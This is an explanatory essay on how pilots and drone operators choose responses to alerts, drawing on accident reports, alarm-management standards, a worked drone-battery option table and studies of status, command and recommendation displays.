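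A small gauge showed the vibration in the left engine, but no alert drew attention to it, and British investigators recommended adding one. Under the NASA criteria, the earliest failure would be "no alert". But the pilots knew from the shaking and the smoke that an engine was in trouble. They failed at the understanding step, because they thought the right-hand engine was the damaged one. Shutting it down would have been reasonable if they had been correct, so practice in choosing between responses would have helped them little. They needed a clear indication of which engine was damaged and a habit of rechecking the gauges before and after shutting one down.

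On 4 February 2015, the right engine (engine 2) of TransAsia flight 235, an ATR 72 twin-propeller airliner, stopped producing thrust soon after take-off from Taipei. The warning display clearly identified engine 2, but the captain said he was pulling back the throttle of engine 1 and did so. The crew later shut engine 1 down. The captain recognised the mistake too late to recover, and 43 people died. Taiwanese investigators found that the crew had not followed the procedure for identifying the failed engine.

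The captain named engine 1 aloud, so his hand did not simply slip. He may have misread the display, which would be a failure of understanding, or he may have acted before he had taken it in. Either way, the accident shows that an operator can act on the wrong part even when an alert correctly identifies the failed one. Requiring one pilot to name the engine and the other to confirm it before anyone touches a lever addresses both possibilities, as long as crews practise this cross-check until they do it even when they are in a hurry.

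It is too early to add Jeju Air flight 2216 to these two. On 29 December 2024 the Boeing 737-800 struck birds on its approach to Muan in South Korea, landed without its wheels down and hit a concrete structure beyond the runway. The crash killed 179 of the 181 people on board, according to 95.5 WSB's *South Korean police seek indictments of 7 transport ministry officials* (2026). The investigators' preliminary report in January 2025 recorded bird remains in both engines but gave no cause. That July, according to press reports, investigators told bereaved families that the crew had shut down the left engine although the right one had more damage. The families objected, and the investigators held back their planned update.

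The investigators missed their promised June 2026 date for a final report and said they would try to publish it by the end of the year, according to NewsTomato's *(단독)기약 없는 무안참사 보고서…사조위 위원장도 3개월째 공석* (2026). The account given to the families is therefore interim and unpublished. Even if it proves right, "the wrong engine" may be too simple, because the crew would have been choosing between two engines that had both taken in birds. It also would not settle who was responsible for the deaths. In August 2026, South Korean police sought the indictment of seven transport ministry officials over the crash.

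### Alerts that crews handled well

All of these findings come from flights that went wrong. Every one of the 28 events in the NASA study included a failed response, as expected in a set of accidents and major upsets. Mumaw and colleagues point out that no public data show how often crews recover from the same hazards, so nobody can calculate how reliably pilots respond to an alert. Nine of the 15 failed stall responses were wrong actions, but for the same reason, this does not mean that pilots get 60% of stall warnings wrong.

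Accident counts can't show which failure happens most often. In an invented example, pilots overlook 1,000 losses of speed in a year and one in 100 ends in a crash, while they respond wrongly to 100 stall warnings and one in ten ends in a crash. Investigators would see ten crashes of each kind, although overlooking a loss of speed was ten times as common. The counts are still useful for deciding which failures to prevent first, since they reflect both how often a failure happens and how dangerous it is.

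Chandra and colleagues studied less serious events, using a NASA database of incidents reported by flight crews. Their search returned 456 records. They excluded 128 with very short accounts and read the rest in random order until they had 20 in which a malfunction affected, or could have affected, control of the aircraft. In most of the 20, the crew found the right checklist and followed it, but in about half, the crew had trouble diagnosing the malfunction. Nearly all the crews diverted or turned back, and they often had trouble deciding when to stop investigating the fault and start planning where to land. An operator whose battery charge is falling faces the same decision, and time spent on diagnosis reduces the resource margin.

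One crew noticed a fuel imbalance before any alert. They suspected a false reading and spent time checking, but the fuel kept falling and low-pressure warnings came on. They followed the checklist for each warning, except that they left the valves between the fuel systems closed to avoid losing more fuel. Then they shut down the engine and landed at once. An analyst who counted every departure from written guidance as a wrong action would have included the decision to leave the valves closed, though it looks sensible. If the flight had crashed, that decision might well have appeared in a table of errors.

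Chandra and colleagues object more generally to grading single actions as right or wrong. The models behind such grades leave out stress and misleading information, and they describe one person, whereas airline pilots work as a crew. The researchers prefer to describe a response as a sequence of decisions, and their account of Qantas 72 shows the advantage. In 2008, faulty sensor data and a software flaw made this Airbus suddenly pitch down twice. The captain could not diagnose the problem, so by the NASA criteria his response failed at understanding. But he worked around it by using the first officer's display and the standby instruments, flew the aircraft by hand and diverted, and nobody died. An operator can sometimes choose well without knowing the cause of a problem, if they can tell which information to trust and which actions remain safe.

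Grading is still useful because descriptions of individual flights are hard to combine into totals. An organisation could use the NASA categories to find the step that fails most often, then reconstruct a few of those cases to learn why it failed.

The Volpe report does not provide the missing success rate, because pilots decide which incidents to report and write the accounts from memory, and Chandra and colleagues chose only 20 of these reports. An earlier study of the same database, by Burian and Barshi, judged that crews had handled the situation well in 25 of 107 reports. Chandra and colleagues do not consider the two results incompatible, given their own small sample. Only three of their 20 reports mentioned training, all favourably, and they drew no conclusion about it.

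The report does cite a figure from routine airline flights. An industry and government working group used data from observers on board and found that malfunctions posed a threat to managing the flight path on about 20% of flights. Since accidents are extremely rare, crews must have handled the great majority of these malfunctions safely. But many were presumably minor, and the figure doesn't show how often crews chose the best response. An organization that runs a drone fleet could collect more useful data by logging every alert, including those that people handled well, along with the options available and the one the operator chose.

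Simulators can also show how often people choose the wrong response, because everyone faces the same failure. Chandra and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment in which Beringer and Harris gave private pilots a fault that made the autopilot trim the nose steadily upwards. The best response was to hold down the autopilot disconnect switch and then pull a circuit breaker. The 25 pilots took about ten seconds on average to respond, and 21 of them began by disconnecting the autopilot. Only three chose the best response. On average, the pilots took another 35 seconds to pull the breaker, and the slowest took almost two minutes.

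## Listing the options and what each one costs

The researchers who gave private pilots a faulty autopilot could judge the pilots' responses only because they had worked out beforehand which response was best. An organisation has to do the same for its own alerts before it can train or judge operators. For each alert, someone needs to list the actions the operator could take, what must be true for each one to work, what it uses up, and how long it remains possible. Refineries and chemical plants have done part of this work for years, so their method is a good place to start.

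### How process plants tie alarms to actions

Plant engineers call their alerts alarms. The International Society of Automation (ISA) first published its alarm standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has a slightly modified version, IEC 62682. Dunn and Sands (2020), in *How to achieve an effective and efficient alarm management program*, define an alarm as a sound or visible signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". A signal that requires no response is therefore not an alarm, even if it is useful.

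In *alarm rationalisation*, a team applies this definition to every existing or proposed alarm. According to ISA's *Alarm Identification and Rationalization* (2016), the team first compares the alarm with the plant's written criteria. If it qualifies, the team records the setpoint (the reading that triggers it), the cause, the consequence and the operator's action. The team then gives the alarm a priority, for example by combining the severity of the consequence with the time the operator has to respond.

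The team also has to check that operators have enough time to respond. In the Control Global interview *Alarm management is more than just rationalization*, Sands explains that the team needs to know how much time there is to prevent the consequence and the longest an operator takes to respond. If a tank will overflow 12 minutes after its alarm and a slow operator needs 15 minutes to stop it, the team has to trigger the alarm earlier or automate the response, because training won't reliably make up the difference.

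The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) assumes that an operator takes ten minutes on average to evaluate an alarm, act, and see the reading recover. A drone operator may have only a few seconds, so it is more important to think through the response in advance.

Rationalisation can be quick, at least on paper. Dunn and Sands describe a programme for an invented company with three similar plants, each with about 4,500 alarms. A team spends two weeks on the first plant, and the other two adopt the results after a three-day review. Two weeks of eight-hour days allows about one minute per alarm, so the team would have to deal with most alarms in groups and would have little time to discuss alternative responses to each. Dunn and Sands estimate savings of about $4.5 million, but this assumes that the programme prevents 70% of the avoidable shutdowns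 and other losses. They also warn that the review can do harm. One of them saw reportable incidents at a company where a well-known contractor had "rationalized critical alarms out of existence".

IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) divides the operator's part into detecting, diagnosing and responding. Unlike the NASA sequence, it has no separate step for choosing an action, presumably because the team should already have chosen one during rationalisation.

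On 20 September 2022, naphtha, a flammable liquid similar to petrol, overflowed into a drum in the fuel-gas system of the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio. Two employees opened valves to drain the drum, which released the naphtha onto the ground, where it formed a vapour cloud. The cloud caught fire and killed them both. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) concluded that they may have mistaken the naphtha for a watery solution. They may also have improvised without knowing the consequences, because the refinery had no established corrective actions for the situation.

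CSB's figures show what the crew could have learned from a list of options. Naphtha was flowing towards the drum at more than 18,700 barrels a day, but the closed drain could remove only about 9,800, so safe draining could not keep up and someone had to cut the inflow. Naphtha reached a furnace about 11 minutes after it began to enter the drum. That left the operators very little time to compare flow rates, particularly as they believed they were dealing with a different liquid.

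They were also swamped with alarms. CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire* reports 3,712 in the nearly 12 hours before the accident, or about 50 every ten minutes. Several operators shared the alarms, but the IChemE Safety Centre's target is about one every ten minutes for each operator's console. With that many alarms, an operator might never have looked at even a very good list. CSB's *Status Change Summary* records a recommendation that ISA add targets for such alarm floods to its standard.

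### From one action to several options

The plant record has a place for the operator's action, and for many alarms in a fixed plant one action may be enough. A drone, aircraft or car can be almost anywhere when an alert comes, and the best action depends on where it is. The record therefore needs a row for each response option and columns for the following:

- **Conditions.** What must be true for the option to work, and how the operator can check it. For "land immediately", the operator might check the ground with the camera.
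- **Cost.** The battery, fuel, height or time the option uses, including the landing itself.
- **Point of loss.** The battery level, position or time after which the option no longer works.
- **Time to start.** How long the operator can wait after the alert before reaching that point.

Waiting to investigate and dangerous actions that are easy to take by accident should each have their own row. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *You Have Control* (2023) describes a drone pilot who had flown for only two hours in the previous 90 days and received an unfamiliar warning. While trying to clear it, the pilot tapped an icon three times within three seconds, having forgotten that this was the emergency command to stop the motors.

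### A worked battery example

The numbers in this example are invented. A drone has a 100 watt-hour (Wh) battery, and an alert comes when the charge is at 22%. The operator wants to keep 10% in reserve, which leaves 12 Wh to use. The drone draws 250 watts, so this will last

12 Wh × 3,600 ÷ 250 W ≈ 173 seconds

Landing takes 40 seconds, so the drone has 133 seconds to reach a landing place. Its airspeed is 12 metres per second (m/s) and the wind is 5 m/s, so its ground speed is 7 m/s upwind and 17 m/s downwind. Home is 1,500 metres directly upwind, and a suitable field is 1,200 metres directly downwind.

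| Wind | Landing place | Ground speed | Flying time | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From home towards the field | Home | 7 m/s | 214 s | −81 s |
| From home towards the field | Field | 17 m/s | 71 s | +62 s |
| From the field towards home | Home | 17 m/s | 88 s | +45 s |
| From the field towards home | Field | 7 m/s | 171 s | −38 s |

With the first wind, the operator should fly to the field. With the wind reversed, the operator should fly home, even though the alert, charge and location are the same. Neither "when the battery is low, fly home" nor "go to the nearest landing place" is therefore right in both cases.

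The option table for the first case looks like this:

| Option | Conditions | Energy used | Lost below | Time to start after the alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly home and land | Clear route and landing pad | 17.7 Wh | 28% | None, already lost |
| Fly to the field and land | Clear route, level ground, no people | 7.7 Wh | 18% | 62 s |
| Land at once | Usable ground directly below | 2.8 Wh | 13% | 133 s |
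| Hover and investigate | A landing option must remain open | 0.7 Wh every 10 s | Depends on the next option | Depends on the next option |

The energy column is power multiplied by the flying and landing time. The point of loss is that energy plus the reserve. At 28%, before the alert came, the operator lost the option of flying home. If getting home matters, the designer should set the alert higher or make it depend on the wind and the distance.

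Starting with the wrong option also uses up the right one. An operator who heads for home moves seven metres further from the field every second. After *t* seconds, the drone can still reach the field only if

t + (1,200 + 7t) / 17 ≤ 133

This gives about 44 seconds, compared with the 62 the operator could have spent hovering. After that, the operator can preserve the reserve only by landing wherever the drone is.

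"Already lost" needs a qualification, because the drone could get home by using the reserve. All 22 Wh would last about 317 seconds, and flying home and landing takes 254. An operator who tried this might land with about 4% left and conclude that the rule was too cautious. But if the battery reading were five percentage points too high, the power would run out about ten seconds before the drone landed. The drone would also run out of power before landing if the headwind were 7 m/s instead of 5.

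The calculation assumes steady wind and constant power and ignores the time needed to turn, so real operators would need a larger margin. Few people could do the calculation in the time available, though a display could. Before a flight, an operator can do it for a few likely places and wind directions and write down the charge below which each place is out of reach.

### Why the battery percentage is not enough

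A percentage describes only the battery, not distance, wind or the ground below. CAA's *Preventing Technical Failures* (2023) cautions that the percentage can also be calculated inaccurately and may fall unevenly, depending on how the pilot flies and on the battery's chemistry.

Battery readings can be wrong by a large margin. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) has published many reports on drones that lost power. In the AAIB's *DJI Matrice 210 UAS* (2018), a drone on a training flight in Jersey was showing 12 minutes of remaining flight time when a low-voltage warning appeared and all four motors stopped. The following year, the AAIB investigated a similar model in Aberdeenshire that had begun to land automatically because of low voltage. It lost power 25 metres up, while its batteries were still showing more charge than they had.

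How fast a drone's battery charge falls can matter more than how much is left. In December 2022, a pilot was preparing to survey a building site in Garstang, Lancashire. During checks at head height, the indicated charge dropped quickly from 95% to 88%. He carried on because 88% was plenty for the flight he had planned. The drone later detected a critically low battery and began an automatic landing that he could not cancel. It then flew erratically and struck a worker on the arm, without causing injury.

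AAIB's *DJI Mavic 2 Enterprise Zoom* (2023) suggests that the pilot might have taken the rapid drop in indicated charge as a reason to abandon the flight. The case against him is not strong, because the battery's own indicator showed between 50% and 75% afterwards, and nobody found out why the drone had detected a low charge or flown erratically. He also never received the ordinary low-battery alert, which he had set at 30%. Landing after the checks would have sacrificed the least of any option he had that day, but only an operator who treats the rate of discharge as a warning would have considered it.

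*Preventing Technical Failures* describes two incidents in which pilots received battery warnings. One pilot did not land immediately after a sudden low-battery warning, and the drone lost power. Another landed after an early warning, restarted the drone, saw a normal percentage and took off again with the same battery. Power failed with 30% showing. The second pilot was right to land, but then trusted the battery reading even though the warning was a reason to doubt it. The CAA advises pilots to replace a suspect battery and to treat any power warning as an emergency. These are short summaries of pilots' own reports, so they don't show what else the pilots were dealing with.

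### What makes a landing place unusable

A place within reach may still be unsuitable for landing, most obviously because of its surface. Aviation Safety Network records a drone that took off near Tingon in Shetland in September 2021 with an indicated charge of 96%. After 75 seconds, while it was over the sea, it gave a critically low battery warning and started to land automatically. The command to land immediately was available, but following it there meant coming down in the water.

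Bystanders can rule out an otherwise suitable landing site. The Garstang pilot's permission required him to stay 50 metres from anyone not involved in the flight, or 30 metres during take-off and landing. So he needed a circle about 60 metres across with no bystanders in it, which is hard to find on a working building site. People also move, so an operator has to check again just before landing.

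Obstacles are harder to judge from a camera view, especially thin ones such as power lines. The CAA reports that some pilots overestimate how well their drones detect obstacles. Obstacle detection may also be unavailable when pilots need it most. During one flight described in the AAIB's *DJI Phantom 4* (2019), the controller displayed a message that obstacle sensing would be disabled during landing.

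Damage also makes the drone less precise, which changes where it can land safely. A gap between trees that is wide enough for an undamaged drone might be too small for a damaged one, so a map of safe landing places made before the flight can be out of date as soon as something breaks.

The condition in the option table should therefore be specific enough to check. If the table says "safe area", the operator has to work out what safe means. "Level, dry ground with nobody within 30 metres and no wires" takes longer to read, but an operator can learn it before the flight and then look for it.

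### What drone pilots describe

Pilots report problems with the battery and the flight home often enough to justify this effort. In the survey by Knieriemen and colleagues, battery problems and problems with the drone's return each appeared in 17 of the 154 situations. One return problem was being unable to activate return-to-home, the function that automatically flies a drone back to its starting point. Pilot error, which included planning mistakes and ignoring warnings, appeared in 36.

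The researchers asked for situations that had happened or realistically could, so these counts are not accident rates. The categories also overlap, because one situation could involve both a weak battery and a pilot's mistake. Most of the pilots worked in agriculture, and 36 of the 55 used drones to find fawns in fields before harvest. Pilots who mostly fly over open fields may have less trouble finding somewhere to land than those who work in cities.

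When the team went on to study alert designs, it left out pilot error because it considered a pilot's mistake important only for the problems it causes later. If a pilot plans a route too close to a tree, for example, the alert needs to be about the tree. That is reasonable for planning mistakes, but not for ignoring a warning, which happens after the alert and is the kind of failure that better alerts or training would have to prevent.

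Two of the eight pilots in the design study wanted each problem, such as a low battery, to have a warning that always looked, sounded and felt the same, so that they would immediately know what to do. A consistent warning should help people recognise the problem. But in the worked example, the right response to a low battery depends on the wind direction, so an operator who always responded the same way would sometimes be wrong.

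### Drone accidents after a warning

On 19 November 2020, a police pilot was flying a drone over Poole, on England's south coast. One of its two batteries disconnected soon after take-off, probably because nobody had pushed it fully into place. The table follows the AAIB's *DJI Matrice M210 Version 1* (2022), except for the last column, which is inferred from the drone's position and speed.

| Time after take-off | Event | Options probably still open |
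|---|---|---|
| 24 s | Battery message includes the words "land as soon as possible" | Land near the pilot |
| 48 s | First "fly with caution" message about wind, with the drone 181 m away | Return or land nearby |
| 7 min | Return-to-home begins 633 m away, but the drone makes no headway | Controlled landing in a built-up area |
| 8 min 28 s | Contact lost 806 m away | None for the pilot |

The drone eventually landed by itself, hit the wall of a house and came to rest on a balcony. Nobody was hurt.

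The pilot noticed the battery message but not the instruction to land. The message appeared silently and vanished after a few seconds, while he was supposed to be watching the drone. Even a pilot who tried to work out the options would have lacked the facts. The disconnected battery still showed 97%, while the connected one was draining fast. When the connected battery reached 58%, the drone had only about 29% of its total battery capacity. The drone had also reduced its top speed because of the lost battery, and the manual did not mention this restriction.

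The pilot chose return-to-home, which works only if the drone can fly faster than the wind. He then switched to sport mode, as his organisation's emergency procedure suggested, expecting a higher top speed. This cancelled return-to-home and made the drone no faster, because its speed was restricted in that mode too. The procedure listed sensible actions but not the conditions under which they would fail.

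The AAIB considered it reasonable that the operator read the wind message as permission to continue. The app used the same wording when the wind exceeded the manufacturer's limit as it had for the earlier, milder warning. An operator is unlikely to choose "land now" when the message implies it is all right to keep flying, so the investigators recommended changing the message as well as adding a sound.

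At the Henley Royal Regatta in June 2022, a drone's low-battery warning came too late. The 28 kg drone was flying from a pontoon on the River Thames to film boat races, and was about 250 metres away when the warning came on. The manufacturer's instruction was to land as soon as possible, and the pilot flew back towards the pontoon. The drone was almost there when it lost control at a height of about 50 metres. It fell onto a boat carrying six people, and one of its batteries landed between two of them. AAIB's *Freefly Systems Inc. Alta X* (2023) puts the energy of the impact at about 13,700 joules, more than 100 times the level that Australian research associates with severe injury.

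Based on his experience with the drone, the pilot had lowered the warning setting from the manufacturer's 44 volts to 42. He normally changed the batteries after three flights, but this was his sixth since the last change. He could not remember checking the voltage before take-off. The AAIB concluded that he might have landed safely if he had kept the manufacturer's setting, and did not criticise his decision to fly back.

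It is hard to say what he should have done instead. There was water all around, with boats on it, and ditching the drone would have destroyed it and might have endangered someone else. If he had listed the options beforehand, he would probably have found that the pontoon was his only good landing place. It would then have been sensible to raise the warning level, the opposite of what he did.

A more recent case comes closest to a simple wrong choice, but the evidence is limited. In December 2025, an operator near Willington, in County Durham, was searching for a missing person at night when a low battery triggered an automatic return. Someone cancelled the return and flew the drone manually, and it hit a power line that nobody had seen. The account in AAIB (2026) is brief, relies largely on information from the operator, and gives no reason for the cancellation. The crew may have wanted to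 continue the search or may have distrusted the automatic route. Either way, taking over used up battery and left a person to avoid obstacles in the dark.

### Running out of fuel while everyone knows it is low

Crewed aircraft have better fuel gauges than drones, more people to watch them and far more time, yet some crews have run out of fuel after knowing it was low. On 28 December 1978, United Airlines flight 173, a DC-8 with 189 people on board, was approaching Portland, Oregon. The crew felt a jolt as the landing gear came down and did not get the normal indication that it had locked. The captain circled near the airport for about an hour while the crew investigated and prepared the passengers for an emergency landing.

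The other two cockpit crew members mentioned the fuel several times. The flight engineer warned that another 15 minutes would leave them very low. The engines then stopped for lack of fuel, and the aircraft crashed about six miles from the airport, killing ten people. The US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the accident to the captain's failure to monitor the fuel and respond to his crew's comments. It also found that the other two had either not fully grasped how serious the situation was or not made this clear to him.

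This was partly a failure of priority, since the crew kept working on the wheels while a worse problem developed. But the two options also had very different drawbacks. Landing with doubtful wheels was risky, though the crew had been preparing for it and could have done it for most of that hour. More checking might have reduced the risk a little, but every minute of it used fuel they needed to land. An option table would have listed, beside "continue checking", the fuel level at which the crew had to start the approach whether or not they had finished.

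## Deciding whether the alert should state the problem, the options or the action

Even with a good list of options, an operator has only a few seconds after an alert to find the right one. The alert can help the operator choose by stating the problem, showing the options with their limits, or commanding an action. The machine can also act by itself and inform the operator. The table applies each design to the worked battery example, in which the drone can reach a field downwind but cannot get home.

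| Design | Low-battery alert | What the operator must still know | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the problem | "Battery 22%" | The options, their conditions and their costs | The operator picks an option that is not available |
| Show the options | "Home: out of reach. Field: leave within 62 seconds. Land here: within 133 seconds" | How to choose between them, and what the software has left out | The operator runs out of time or trusts an incomplete list |
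| Command an action | "Fly to the field" | How to do it, and when to refuse | The command is wrong or unclear |
| Let the machine act | "Flying to the field" | What the machine is doing, and when to override it | The machine's rule does not fit, or the operator cancels a good action |

Each step down the table reduces the operator's work but requires better data. A drone that can measure its battery charge can state the problem. To tell the operator to fly to the field, it must also measure the wind and detect people on the ground.

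### Stating the problem

A status alert is the easiest design to get right, because the machine only has to detect a fault. It also leaves the operator free to use facts that no sensor measures, such as boats gathering under the drone. But it helps only people who already know their options. Many of the novices in the drone experiment did not know theirs, and some asked for a hint.

Professionals have gaps in their knowledge too. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a project to build a cockpit system that measures how ice is affecting an aircraft. The project's human-factors team sent a survey to 6,407 regional-airline pilots, and the 386 replies revealed gaps in knowledge and misconceptions about icing. Of those who replied, 93% relied mainly on looking for ice, although pilots cannot always see the tail. Because only 6% of the pilots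 replied, the survey is a poor guide to how common such gaps are. Still, a display that reports ice on the tail is little use to a pilot who doesn't know how to respond to it.

### Status and command displays in icing

Sarter and Schroeder's *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001), from the same project, tested whether pilots do better with a diagnosis or an instruction. Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tailplane (the small horizontal wing at the tail), and four with no ice. The location matters because recovering from a tailplane stall takes roughly the opposite of the usual stall response. Nine pilots had a status display that showed where the ice was, nine had a command display, and nine had neither. The researchers made the displays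 wrong 30% of the time.

Both displays helped when they were right. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than those with no display at all. Bragg and colleagues give the stall rates, with the two displays combined:

| Information | Stalls |
|---|---|
| No display | 30.00% |
| Accurate display | 18.08% |
| Inaccurate display | 88.89% |

These figures make it possible to estimate whether the displays were worth having. With information that was right 70% of the time, the overall stall rate would be

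0.7 × 18.08% + 0.3 × 88.89% ≈ 39%

This is worse than the 30% for pilots with no display. By the same arithmetic, a display would have to be right about 83% of the time for pilots to do as well as they do without one. The estimate is rough. It assumes the three rates come from comparable approaches, and the 88.89% may rest on few cases, since it is exactly eight in nine. Pilots might also rely more on a more reliable display, and do even worse when it failed.

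Wrong information did the most harm when it came from a command display or when the icing was unfamiliar. *Automation bias* means following a machine's advice when other available information shows it is wrong. The pilots had such information, because the simulator reproduced the shaking that ice causes in a real aircraft. Sarter and Schroeder judged status displays less vulnerable to automation bias. One possible reason is that a pilot who still has to work out a response gets another chance to notice that the diagnosis doesn't fit.

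They concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the advice is perfectly reliable. That seems too strict, since a command that is right 99% of the time could prevent far more accidents than it causes. Bragg and colleagues are more flexible, suggesting command displays for urgent problems and status displays where a wrong action would be very harmful or the pilot has more time. But a stall near the ground, the hardest case, fits both categories because it is urgent and a wrong response can be fatal.

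Estimating how often an alert's advice will be wrong in each kind of situation is more useful than estimating an overall average, which can be misleading. Advice that is right 95% of the time may still be wrong in most unfamiliar emergencies, when operators are least able to catch the mistake.

### How TCAS changed an unclear command

Airliners already carry a command display for avoiding collisions. The traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS) detects other aircraft on a collision course and shows the pilot how to change the rate of climb or descent. A command suits this situation because the pilot has very little time, and two pilots who chose for themselves might both decide to climb.

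One TCAS command, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", meant that the pilot should climb or descend more slowly, at 2,000, 1,000, 500 or 0 feet per minute. The spoken command didn't include the rate or whether to go up or down, so the pilot had to get both from the display. Flight Safety Foundation (2009) reports that some crews manoeuvred in the wrong direction. The command accounted for nearly two-thirds of all TCAS commands in European airspace. According to NBAA (2012), a business aviation association, the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL found that pilots often increased their vertical speed when they should have reduced it.

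Version 7.1 of TCAS replaced this command with "Level off, level off". EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) tells pilots to promptly stop climbing or descending, and not to wait until the next flight level (a standard cruising altitude). The warning is sensible because pilots routinely level off at an assigned altitude and might do so here out of habit. The *ACAS II Bulletin* (2014) explains that they must then stay level until TCAS announces "clear of conflict" or gives another command.

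The change simplified the response as well as the wording. The old command had four possible target rates and the new one has a single target, so the pilot no longer needs to look up a number. The disadvantage is that some aircraft now level off when a slower climb would have been enough. For a command that people must follow within seconds, the simpler response seems worth that disadvantage.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory studied whether levelling off is a safer manoeuvre, using more than eight million simulated encounters based on flight tracks recorded in US airspace. These simulations could not show whether pilots understand the words, because simulated pilots cannot misunderstand a phrase. Measuring the effect of the wording would require comparing how often real pilots went the wrong way before and after the change. An airline could do this with its own flight recordings.

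### Showing the options

TCAS can give a command because its software has most of the relevant facts. Choosing where to land often involves several goals and depends on facts that the software lacks. The landing gear of Hapag-Lloyd flight 3378, from Crete to Hanover, did not fully retract, which increased fuel consumption. The captain could have landed at Zagreb but tried to reach Vienna, and the aircraft ran out of fuel and crash-landed short of the runway. In *Resilience Through Appropriation*, Zhang, Storath and colleagues (2023) think he probably chose Vienna because it suited the airline better.

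Airline pilots were interviewed about two prototype aids for choosing a diversion airport. One ranked the airports, while the other highlighted facts the pilot should know. The pilots said they would not trust such an aid blindly, but they also did not want to work out during an emergency how far to trust it. They said they begin choosing an airport well before anything goes wrong, because they keep a backup plan in mind during normal flight.

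Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, then compared the two kinds of aid in a flight simulator. They divided 32 professional pilots into four groups of eight. All the pilots had a table of nearby airports showing the weather, runway details, flying time and fuel left on arrival. The first group had only this table. For the second, the software also recommended up to three airports once an emergency began. The third had continuous support, in which yellow and red marks showed possible problems at each airport, both before and during the emergency. The fourth had continuous support and then recommendations.

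In the most revealing of the three scenarios, a power cut closed the airport at Hamburg, and the software recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. But Hanover was filling up because other flights bound for Hamburg were diverting there too. The software did not take traffic into account, and the researchers had told the pilots that it considered only what was in the table. If a pilot asked about traffic, the researchers replied that Hanover was running out of room.

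| Group | Chose Hanover | Avoided Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Pilots with recommendations alone chose Hanover significantly more often than pilots with only the table (p = 0.02, one-sided test). The other two groups did not differ significantly from the table-only group. Zhang and colleagues conclude that recommendations alone stop pilots from thinking beyond the software's limits, and that continuous support helps pilots think beyond them.

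The numbers support only part of this. The results for recommendations alone and for both aids together differ by three pilots, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.16 on the same test). The last column measures independent thinking more directly than the choice of airport does, since two pilots in the table-only group avoided Hanover for other reasons, such as Berlin being closer. On that measure, recommendations and the plain table also differ by three pilots, with the same p-value. There is fairly good evidence that pilots tend to take a recommendation, but weaker evidence that it keeps them from noticing what the software has missed.

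Continuous support also influenced pilots, which shows that a display can push people towards a choice without recommending anything. Berlin's runway was slightly wet, and the software marked this in red. Pilots with the plain table dismissed the wet runway or did not mention it. Many who saw the red mark found it hard to ignore, even though they considered the runway safe, and one admitted looking at Hanover because of it.

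Recommendations also saved less time than one might expect. In a scenario with a failed engine, pilots with continuous support decided 99 seconds sooner on average than pilots with only the table, and those with both aids decided 119 seconds sooner. Recommendations alone saved 85 seconds, which was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Pilots who had not followed the situation beforehand had to check the recommendation first, while those who already had a plan could use it as confirmation.

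In interviews afterwards, 30 of the 32 pilots said the greatest benefit was having so much information in one place. Seventeen wanted to know exactly what the figures covered, for example whether the fuel left on arrival included the final reserve. On a drone display, "three minutes of battery left on arrival" could likewise mean a comfortable margin or a landing on reserve, so the display should state whether the figure includes the reserve.

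*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) draws on the diversion study to argue that software should support the whole process of deciding, and that any recommendation should be easy to check or come after help with the earlier steps. This approach is attractive for an airline pilot, who may have several minutes and would normally have a colleague to consult. An operator with ten seconds cannot read a table of airports, so the software would have to cut the list to two or three options, and the operator would need to know the landing places before the alert came.

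### Highlighting what matters for the next action

As a more modest change to their drone display, Gundappa and colleagues propose highlighting the icons that matter for the next action, such as the landing icon, as well as those that explain the problem. They also suggest that when the software cannot decide between several ways to handle a problem, the spoken message could name each one with its advantages and drawbacks.

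The later experiments with the drone scenarios did not test this proposal, because they varied the number of buttons and not the highlighting. The diversion study comes closer to testing it, since its coloured marks showed the limits of each airport rather than the cause of the emergency. Fourteen of the pilots said the marks helped them spot these limits quickly. But as the wet runway at Berlin shows, a mark on a minor drawback can look like a reason to reject the option.

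There is also a limit to how much a display can usefully highlight. The drone display had ten icons. If a propeller is damaged and an obstacle is ahead, two icons show the problem, and the landing, altitude and battery icons might all affect the response. Highlighting all five would turn half the icons yellow, and the operator would still have to work out which icon ruled out which button.

The alert might be clearer if it showed the limit on the response itself, for example by greying out "land immediately" and adding "no landing here". A good test would compare this design with both kinds of highlighting in the scenarios the researchers dropped.

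### Letting the machine act

If software can work out the right response, it can sometimes carry it out as well. The case for automating the response is strongest when one response is nearly always right and a person may be too slow or unable to act. On the F-16 fighter, for example, the automatic ground-collision avoidance system rolls the wings level and pulls up if the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted. The system handles only this danger, and almost any aircraft flying towards the ground needs the same manoeuvre, so it has few responses to choose from.

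Some small aircraft have emergency autoland, which makes the harder choice of where to land. If the pilot collapses, a passenger can press a button, and the system selects an airport, flies there and lands. It needs a suitable runway within reach, so it cannot replace a pilot who has to choose a field to land in.

Drones commonly respond to a low battery automatically, but they follow a much simpler rule. In Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, the autopilot starts a return-to-home when the battery falls below a set level or the signal is lost. The operator can have the drone land at the nearest prepared landing pad instead. In the battery example, a rule of returning home or of landing at the nearest pad can fail, depending on the wind, so a machine that follows a fixed rule can make the same mistake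 as a person who does.

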